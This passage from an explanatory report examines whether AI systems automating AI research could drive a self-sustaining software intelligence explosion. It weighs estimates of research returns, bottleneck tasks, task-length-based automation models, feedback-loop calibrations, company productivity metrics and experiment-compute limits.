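The cut applies to the paper-based estimates too, because producing papers takes compute as well as labour. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the lowest of the three from 1.2 to 0.4. The central estimates all end up below 1. Ho and Whitfill say this of all their estimates, but the top of the language-model range falls only to about 1.07, still just above the threshold. The same cut reverses the result of the 17-month calculation in the previous section. With λ reduced from 1.40 to 0.47 and β still at 1.01, each doubling takes about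 46 per cent longer than the last.

This is the strongest historical argument against an r above 1, but it rests on three years of data from one company. OpenAI also benefited from research elsewhere, and academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. But the labour-only figure would reach 1 only if total research effort had grown by about 44 per cent a year, compared with the roughly 3.2-fold growth used in the calculation. Outside research would have to account for a great deal of the progress to raise r that much.

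The compute share is also open to question. Davidson argues that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Since leading models have grown along with the supply of chips, companies can't run many more of these experiments than before, and growth in compute may have contributed less to past progress than its size suggests. Even so, he lowers his central estimate of r to about 3 because compute has been growing, and argues for a further cut because the scale of hardware would be fixed. Ho and Whitfill's central language-model estimate would stay above 1 after the cut only if compute's share were below about 47 per cent. A spending share also describes small changes to the present mix of people and chips, so it is weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase in research labour would do.

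### Gains that the estimates leave out

Nearly all these estimates measure training efficiency, so they miss most improvements made after pretraining. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single post-training innovation often improved performance on particular tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. Ho and Whitfill's second calculation uses OpenAI's staff count, which includes people who work on such improvements, so it includes their effort but leaves out much of what they achieved.

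Forethought thinks that including these gains, along with methods that make models run faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting abilities that no efficiency measure captures might double it again. These two adjustments help explain why its best-guess range for r extends to 4, although most estimates for individual fields are between 1 and 2. Forethought then roughly halves the range, to between 0.5 and 2, to allow for fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill apply a threefold cut for the same reason.

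The full upward adjustment would raise r above 1, as the hypothesis requires. Doubling the labour-only figure of 0.32 twice gives about 1.3, whereas doubling it once gives only 0.64. But one large gain from post-training wouldn't double r, because r depends on how fast software keeps improving. Post-training would have to improve efficiency threefold every year, on top of the threefold annual gain from better training. A single fivefold innovation equals only about a year and a half of improvement at that rate.

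Forethought's adjustment also assumes that separate gains multiply. Gundlach and colleagues tested several training improvements whose individual gains, multiplied together, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but combining them achieved only 7.9-fold. Nobody has shown that post-training gains overlap with training gains to the same extent. If they do, the upward adjustment is too large, and r for a fixed stock of chips is more likely below 1 than above it.

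## Partial automation and bottleneck tasks

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to a company whose AI systems do all the research. Until AI systems do all of it, improvements depend partly on work that only people can do. For example, AI might write all the code and analyse every result while people still decide which experiments get a large share of the chips. Faster coding would then mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting for a decision.

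Economists know this problem as the Baumol effect. When some tasks become fast and cheap, the tasks that don't improve take up a growing share of the cost and limit overall progress. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these lagging tasks "weak links" and argue that they restrain how much automation can increase economy-wide growth. According to Benjamin Jones (2025), AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

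### How high the ceiling is

Let α (alpha) be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and suppose the company has unlimited AI labour for those tasks. Tadepalli proves that research output can then rise to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the same people would produce without AI. The symbol σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how far plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, it can't make up for it at all, just as extra wheels don't make up for a missing engine. Between 0 and 1, extra work on the plentiful tasks helps, but the scarce ones still limit the total. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

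| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | about 130,000 times |

In the 90 per cent row, AI takes over nine-tenths of the tasks. The people who did them can move to the remaining tenth, so each of those tasks gets ten times as many people. If σ is 0, output rises only by this factor of ten. If σ is 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the work on each task, which is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. A task with unlimited AI labour has a reciprocal of zero, so only the human tenth adds to the average, and output rises by another factor of ten.

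A tenfold ceiling would seriously restrict an intelligence explosion, while a 370-fold one would leave a lot of room for it. Yet Tadepalli says no estimate of σ exists for AI labour and human researchers. He takes 0.61 from GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy. Similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily machines have replaced workers in general.

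The ceiling also assumes that people are just as useful after they change jobs. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to doubt this, since extra researchers help only if they can divide the work. If the bottleneck is a few decisions about research direction, moving hundreds of programmers onto it may add nothing. Without the tenfold gain from moving people, the three ceilings at 90 per cent automation fall to 1 (no speedup), 10 and about 37 times.

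### Why AI must become both more capable and cheaper to run

No company has unlimited AI labour, so Tadepalli also models how much of it a fixed stock of chips can supply. Software progress helps by raising both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the amount of work each chip yields on those tasks).

The table below uses his formula with σ = 0.5. It again gives research output as a multiple of what the human workforce would produce alone, and AI labour as a multiple of that workforce.

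| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 times as much AI labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises research output from 3.6 to 4. If AI labour stays at ten times the human workforce, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to output, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks. Output reaches the hundreds only when both AI labour and the share of tasks it can do increase.

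To close the loop, Tadepalli assumes that each 1 per cent rise in software quality raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) per cent. Research output then improves the software through the same equation as before, with λ for crowding and β for the rising difficulty of new ideas. This gives two versions of r:

efficiency returns = λη / β

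capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates in the long run.

If efficiency returns are too low, the AI workforce grows too slowly to keep up as new ideas get harder to find, no matter how many tasks it can do. The tasks that still need humans limit what even a growing AI workforce can achieve if capability returns are too low.

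In this model, people's share of research tasks never reaches zero, but it might fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent and then to 0.1 per cent. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 10,000 and then to a million. So an explosion doesn't require full automation if automation advances quickly enough. This is useful for forecasting because researchers can measure the speed of automation now.

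Tadepalli uses "efficiency" and "capability" more narrowly than usual. If an AI system writes better code at the same running cost, he counts the gain as efficiency. Capability rises only when AI becomes able to do a task that previously needed a person. He still assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable, but only within each task, where he considers the assumption more acceptable.

The definitions also treat an AI system that chooses research directions far better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. If superhuman judgement led to discoveries that no amount of ordinary judgement could produce, the model would understate the chance of an explosion.

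### Turning task lengths into a rate of automation

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories weighted by staff time, but it released only the totals. Tadepalli therefore estimates the rate of automation from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

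A time horizon doesn't show how much of research consists of tasks within that horizon, so he also needs the distribution of task lengths. He assumes that AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the share of all working hours spent on tasks shorter than the horizon.

For the long tasks, he assumes a Pareto distribution, so each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining human work. He fits the distribution to 96 METR tasks that skilled people completed under timed conditions, and finds that this fraction is about 60 per cent. If people still did 20 per cent of the work when the time horizon was one day, they would do 8 per cent at two days and about 3 per cent at four.

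Since 2023, the time horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days. Larger training runs caused part of that growth, and they wouldn't continue with a fixed stock of chips, so Tadepalli credits software with only 46 per cent of it. As continuous yearly rates, the rest of the calculation is:

- The part of time-horizon growth due to software is 0.88.
- The share of work that only people can do shrinks at 1.16, the software rate multiplied by 1.31, the steepness of the Pareto curve.
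- The human ceiling rises at 1.16 / 0.39, or about 2.97, because 1 − σ is 0.39.
- Staff at leading AI companies, his measure of research effort, grew at 0.86.

Capability returns are therefore 2.97 / 0.86, or about 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the human ceiling about 11-fold, although the ceiling only needs to double.

Tadepalli averages four estimates of efficiency growth. Half the weight goes to 1.17 a year, the rate at which better algorithms have cut the compute needed to run openly available models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The other half is split equally among three estimates from training: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for computer vision, and 0.09 for the part of language-model progress that doesn't depend on the scale of the computers. The average is 0.92, so efficiency returns are 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Doubling research effort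 makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the required doubling.

### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

Both conditions hold at these central values, but every input is uncertain. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges based on the published evidence. The 95 per cent intervals were 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns.

| Conditions that hold | Share of draws |
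|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

When the explosion fails in these simulations, it is usually because the chips can't supply enough AI labour. Efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws.

Tadepalli's figure of 49 per cent is the share of input combinations that meet both conditions, with inputs drawn from ranges he chose to span the evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The data are noisy and describe past AI development. They also cover different periods, with staff growth covering the years since late 2022 and the estimate of running efficiency covering only April 2024 to November 2025. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

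The result is sensitive to debatable choices, such as whether to include the 0.09 estimate, which excludes large-scale gains that a company with many chips could still use. Leaving it out and keeping the other weights in proportion raises efficiency returns to about 1.26. By a rough calculation, the share of draws meeting the efficiency condition would then rise from 56 to about 70 per cent.

However, counting experiment compute as part of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI, lowers the estimate of efficiency returns to 0.80.

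The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. Learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24 per cent. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produce an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fastest fifth.

### Are longer tasks simply harder?

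The capability returns of 3.45, which look comfortably high, depend on the assumption that task length measures difficulty. Tadepalli supports this assumption with a model by Toby Ord in which an AI system has a constant chance of failing for each hour the task would take a human. Longer tasks are then harder because they give the system more chances to fail, and a system with fewer failures per hour can do longer tasks.

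That is plausible for a long programming task with many steps, but less so for a task that depends on an ability AI lacks. An experienced researcher might need five minutes to see that a promising result comes from a flawed experiment, and a week to rewrite the code that ran it. If difficulty for AI depended only on task length, AI would manage the five-minute task long before the week-long one, but it could manage the rewrite first.

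Time horizons could keep growing without AI ever automating short tasks of this kind. If these tasks made up 2 per cent of research work, research output could never exceed 50 times the human level with σ = 0, or 2,500 times with σ = 0.5. An explosion could still begin and raise output greatly, but it would eventually slow down.

METR's tasks are a poor test of whether such work exists because they are scored automatically, have a clearly defined scope, and need little outside context. METR rated them on 16 features that make real work messy, and the average task had 3.2. By contrast, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They also say nobody has data on which research tasks are likely to stay hard to automate.

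Even if length is a good measure of difficulty, there is little data on long tasks. Tadepalli fits the Pareto curve to just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so any claim about projects lasting weeks or months is an extrapolation. If he starts the curve at one hour instead of four, its steepness falls from 1.31 to 0.52, which lowers capability returns to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 while keeping the original curve has almost the same effect on returns. With both changes, capability returns fall to about 0.5, and the condition fails.

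An AI system that fails half the time can't replace a researcher, but the time horizon for 80 per cent success has doubled as quickly as the one for 50 per cent. The calculation uses only the growth rate, so a stricter standard would delay automation without changing the estimated returns.

### When AI can reach only the easier ideas

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) most directly challenges this picture of steadily advancing automation. It represents possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly, while AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) pick quickly but only up to a certain height.

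Suppose a tree has 100 apples and agents can reach 60 of them. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, 30 low ones and 20 high ones remain. Agents can soon pick the 30 low apples, but they can't reach the 20 high ones, however many agents there are. People then resume picking from a tree with fewer apples, and in each period they remove the same percentage of what remains as before. The agents have given research a one-time boost without permanently increasing its pace.

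In the usual models, better AI either makes human researchers more productive or replaces them, so progress speeds up and stays faster. Cunningham and Shetty instead predict a jump in progress with each new generation of agents, followed by diminishing returns. A company would spend first on agents, because they are cheaper, and shift spending back to human researchers once the easy improvements ran low. Progress could still look smooth, because companies release models often and human discoveries create new easy improvements for agents to find.

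Some evidence fits this pattern. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that worked, for a total improvement of roughly 11 per cent. Karpathy said the gains were real but not groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as quickly as possible, two improvements that AI helped find cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Muon, a training method that people invented, cut it by 21 per cent.

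The comparison with Muon is somewhat unfair because Muon came in 2024, when training still took about half an hour. By early 2026 contestants had cut the time to 1.4 minutes, so large gains were harder for anyone to find. The evidence also ends in spring 2026, and the model predicts that stronger agents will reach more ideas. Anthropic says that the share of research and development work its AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026, though that could partly reflect wider use of existing abilities.

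This model creates another difficulty for time horizons. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a person could in a week to a month. But running the agent again wouldn't produce another week or month of progress, because the first run would have found most of the improvements the agent could make. A test that starts from code no agent has worked on will therefore give a longer time horizon than one that starts from code agents have already improved. A company whose agents work on the same software every day would increasingly be starting from already improved code.

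The loop can still sustain itself. Cunningham and Shetty extend the model so that each improvement raises the reach of the next generation of agents. Suppose every two improvements raise that reach by one step. If each step brings three more improvements within reach, the next generation gains one and a half steps, and the one after that gains more. If each step brings only one, the gains halve each time. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' present reach, which is unknown.

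Cunningham and colleagues point out that feedback can be strong enough for acceleration at one time and too weak later, which would produce a growth spurt. In the apple tree analogy, agents might move quickly through a crowded stretch of branches and then stall at a sparse one until people got past it. Tadepalli assumes that every doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, which rules out this kind of stall.

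The two models also disagree about what is scarce. In Tadepalli's central estimate, AI gains new abilities quickly, and the main worry is whether the chips can run enough of it. Cunningham and Shetty assume plenty of AI labour, so cheaper agents would only find the same easy ideas sooner. If their picture is closer to the truth, measuring running costs more precisely would help little in judging how likely an explosion is, and the difficulty of the remaining ideas would matter much more.

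### Feedback from the rest of the economy

Bottlenecks in software research matter less if progress elsewhere helps overcome them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which advances in one make research in others more productive. It also includes an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

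Cunningham and colleagues, who build on this work, show how feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress separately can do so together. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software makes further software progress 0.8 per cent faster through better AI researchers. This loop would fade by itself, because progress accelerates only if the speed-up exceeds 1 per cent. If the same improvement also raises revenue, and the extra research spending makes progress another 0.3 per cent faster, the total is 1.1 per cent and progress accelerates.

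Davidson and colleagues use a simple model based on trends in AI progress to simulate full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation of research in other fields. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They also find that bottleneck tasks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough, which agrees with Tadepalli's finding that the speed of automation matters more than its completeness. But the simulation includes better hardware and a growing economy, so it could reach a singularity even if software progress on a fixed stock of chips would fade.

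## How strong the loop is today

AI systems already do much of AI research, so the feedback loop exists. It is harder to tell whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, because AI companies publish a lot about what their systems do but very little about how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to connect the two.

### Multiplying round the loop

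One way to model AI development is as a diagram of arrows. One arrow runs from software efficiency to AI capability, because better training methods produce a more capable model on the same chips. A second arrow completes the loop by running from capability to the speed at which software improves, because more capable AI gets more research done. Each arrow's strength is called its elasticity, which is the percentage change in the quantity at its head when the quantity at its tail rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same.

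The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Suppose 1 per cent better software makes AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI makes software improve 0.8 per cent faster. The loop then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. If the strength of either arrow were close to zero, the loop would be weak even if the other arrow were strong.

Software also affects its own progress directly, because past discoveries can make later ones easier or harder. In the equation that most models use, the strength of this effect is 1 − β. The strengths of separate loops add up, as with the economic loop in the previous section. An effect of 0.3 therefore brings the total to 0.7, which is below the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration.

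For measurement, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into three numbers that must multiply to more than 1:

- the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort, which is r with people, chips and AI labour all counted as effort
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from better software

### A threshold of 15 per cent a point

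Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They set r at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Their estimate of the third number works out at about 4.5 index points for each doubling of software efficiency.

They have almost no evidence for the second number, so they calculate how large it would need to be. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when doubling software efficiency at least doubles research effort. Spread over 4.5 points, that doubling of research effort is about 15 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

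The closest available comparison covers a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a real fourfold gain would be an increase of only 9 per cent per point, compounded.

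A fourfold gain in people's output raises research effort less than fourfold, because research needs chips as well as labour. If labour contributes a third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI, four times the labour raises total effort only about 1.6-fold. The table shows the loop strength that different gains would imply, using the same r and the same 16 points. The percentages are continuous rates.

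| Gain in total research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Loop strength (threshold is 1) | How many times stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 3% | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 11.7-fold | 15% | 1 | – |

These are averages, but the loop's present strength depends on the most recent gains. If a fourfold rise in research effort had come entirely from the last eight points, each point would be worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

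Their other way of estimating the missing number uses budget shares, as Ho and Whitfill did for OpenAI. The gain per point is AI labour's share of research spending multiplied by the value of a smarter model relative to more copies. Older studies put that relative value between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold once running AI researchers took up about half the research budget, while at 0.15 it would fall just short even if they took up all of it.

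No company publishes that share. Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low, but it may be rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth also complicates the estimate of r. If AI labour has made research effort grow faster than threefold a year and software progress has not sped up to match, r is now below 1.

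In a research note for METR, two of the nine economists behind the calibration call it "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also write that productivity gains are below the threshold and probably approaching it, but they cite the same calibration, so their claim is not an independent estimate.

### What the companies count

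Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

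The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026. They compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, which was not yet public, with what they would have produced without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. In a broader METR survey of technical workers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

People are poor judges of this effect. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The reviewers criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

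Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how independently Claude works, using an Epoch AI scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 per cent of the measured work was at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

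Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other work records. There is no standard method for this, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also can't be converted into a speed-up, because a task can move from level 3 to level 4 without finishing any sooner. The person who used to direct it closely may still have more time for something else.

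OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, total agent time was less than total human working time. But an hour of agent time could be worth much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's time, and running four agents at once raises the figure even if three of them produce nothing useful.

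In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning AI that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of researchers' use of agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

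### Execution and judgement

AI's research ability is most impressive when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't apply to real training runs.

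In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the safety problem of using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

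The evidence on judgement is weaker. Anthropic asked models to suggest the next step at 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone off course. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. So AI can often improve on a researcher's mistake, but researchers who always followed its advice would also replace many good decisions with worse ones.

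Cunningham and colleagues also cite four attempts by Trehan and Chopra to have AI do research autonomously, which exposed weaknesses in judgement and execution. Anthropic replies that large breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal before its judgement matches a good researcher's.

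### Why most of the code can mean a small speed-up

Suppose an engineer writes 100 lines of code a day. She then gets an AI agent that writes another 900 lines, mostly tests, charts and small tools that she would never have bothered to make. AI now writes 90 per cent of the code, although she still writes as much as before and has saved no time. The extra code may be useful, but it isn't nine times as valuable as hers.

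Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. If output per engineer rose eightfold and Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably write less than that themselves, because Claude's share is above 80 per cent and the rest includes automatically generated code. But the two figures alone don't show that engineers write fewer lines than they did in 2024.

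Anthropic also reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this work. But it did not save the company four years of research time, because people would otherwise have left it undone.

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because much of the extra code would have little value. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code, and that its staff now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

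The bottleneck tasks described in the previous section limit the gains here too. An engineer who spends 40 per cent of her time writing code can get at most 1.7 times as much done, even if AI reduces that time to zero. Faster researchers also still compete for the same chips to run their experiments.

The final step, how much progress speeds up when researchers work faster, is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this would mean a gain of about 40-fold, which should speed up progress by much more than a factor of two. Redwood guesses that speeding up researchers fivefold would be enough to double the pace of progress.

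These positions imply different exponents in a standard formula, in which progress rises with labour raised to some power. Doubling progress takes a 40-fold gain if the power is about 0.19, an eightfold gain if it is one-third (Ho and Whitfill's figure), and a fivefold gain if it is about 0.43. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, so on any of these assumptions AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of progress in March 2026.

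### Whether progress has sped up

A strong loop should eventually produce faster growth in capability. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) estimates that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its current strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on the table's scale. The table's top row, where a fourfold gain in labour raises total research effort 1.6-fold, falls within that range. Naam's estimate is therefore compatible with the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues if chips contribute most of research effort.

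Naam also saw no sign that the rate of AI progress was still rising, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a later essay on the same blog. The essay also describes an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. A company can still keep up its pace by spending more, but a software-only loop would need no extra inputs.

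Public data show one clear acceleration. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Claude Code was released ten months later, so AI agents doing research are an unlikely cause. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

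Anthropic's internal version of the index rose more steeply in spring 2026, when the company added Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that progress became 1.86 times as fast if the new trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it starts at Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview seems to have been larger than earlier Claude models. If so, part of the jump came from extra compute, and progress could slow again once compute returns to its usual trend.

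Stronger evidence came in autumn 2026. After receiving extensive access to Anthropic, METR staff concluded that by October the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had disclosed in the filing for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports both statements.

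METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If METR is right, Naam's view that progress had stopped accelerating no longer holds for at least one leading company. But outsiders can't check the result properly, because it relies on Anthropic's own index and on data that the public report redacts. Other sceptics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

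The restriction to well-specified tasks also means that a real acceleration in software could be a poor guide to how quickly AI is becoming more capable in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI optimise algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter in the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become much better at improving benchmark scores and training code while improving slowly at work where success is hard to measure.

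Even if the pace has truly doubled, the loop could still be below the threshold. Suppose the loop has a strength of one half, and growth in staff and chips brings one unit of progress a year. The resulting better AI adds half a unit, which adds another quarter, and so on, for a total of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units. If AI caused 80 per cent of the doubling METR found, it made progress about 1.8 times as fast, which corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.44.

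That calculation assumes that the feedback has had time to take full effect, so the true strength could be higher. Even a loop above the threshold would double the pace before raising it further. At a strength of one half, the pace would then level off at about double as long as staff and chips kept growing steadily, whereas above the threshold it would keep rising even if they stopped growing.

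## Compute for experiments

The AI researchers in a software-only explosion would all have to share a fixed stock of chips. Many sceptics regard this as the hypothesis's most serious weakness, because researchers can only find out whether a new training method works by training a model with it, which takes chips.

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 large experiments a month, and its researchers come up with 300 ideas a month that deserve a test. If AI makes the workforce a thousand times larger, the researchers might come up with 300,000 ideas a month, but the chips can still run only 100 experiments. The extra researchers would help at first by choosing experiments more carefully, catching mistakes before a run starts and stopping runs that are clearly failing. Once every experiment is as well chosen and well run as it can be, more researchers would only add to the ideas waiting to be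 tested. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, AI companies are already short of compute for experiments rather than short of researchers.

A proponent might accept this and reply that a company running near-perfect experiments would still progress very quickly. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson gives the sceptic's answer that ideas keep getting harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last. If the number of experiments can't grow, progress slows again after the initial jump.

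### How low the ceiling could be

Economists have a standard formula for how labour and equipment combine in production, and it makes the objection precise:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and Y is the research they produce together, which Davidson treats as the pace of software progress. The weight α sets how much compute matters compared with labour at the start. σ is again the elasticity of substitution, but between labour and compute rather than between research tasks. The formula is called a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function because it assumes that σ stays the same whatever the ratio of compute to labour.

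Set K and L to 1 at the start, then hold K there while L grows. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains. With equal weights, Y can never exceed

2^(σ/(1−σ))

The exponent is 1 when σ is 0.5, 2 when σ is 0.67 (two-thirds) and 5 when σ is 0.83 (five-sixths), so the ceilings are 2, 4 and 32 times the starting pace. The table also shows how quickly research approaches them.

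| σ | 10 times as much labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

The ceilings also depend on the weights. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending at OpenAI. If compute is given that weight, the ceilings fall to 1.5, 2.25 and about 7.6.

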